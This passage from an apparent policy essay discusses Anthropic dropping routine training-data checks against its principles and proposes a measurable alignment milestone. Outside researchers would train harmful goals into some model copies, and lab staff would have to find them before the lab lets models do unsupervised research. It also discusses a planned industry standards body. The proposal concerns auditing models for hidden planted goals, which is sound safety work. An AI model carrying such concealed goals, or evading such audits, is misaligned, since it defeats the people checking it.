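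Alignment research is harder to schedule. Anthropic tried regularly checking its training data against its published principles, found nothing its other reviews had missed, and stopped doing so routinely. Dropping an unproductive check makes sense, but retiring the wider goal in October 2026 left the company's public roadmap without a dated research goal for alignment, the area where the science is least settled.

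A laboratory can still set a measurable alignment milestone without knowing when it will be met. For example, outside researchers could train harmful goals into ten copies of a model and mix them with ten normal ones. The laboratory's staff would have to find at least nine of the altered copies and wrongly flag no more than one of the normal ones. The laboratory wouldn't let its models do research unsupervised until the staff succeeded, even if that took three times as long as planned.

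This arrangement needs a judge that rivals and governments accept. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It would judge its own founders' models, so a government that relied on it would also need its own inspectors.
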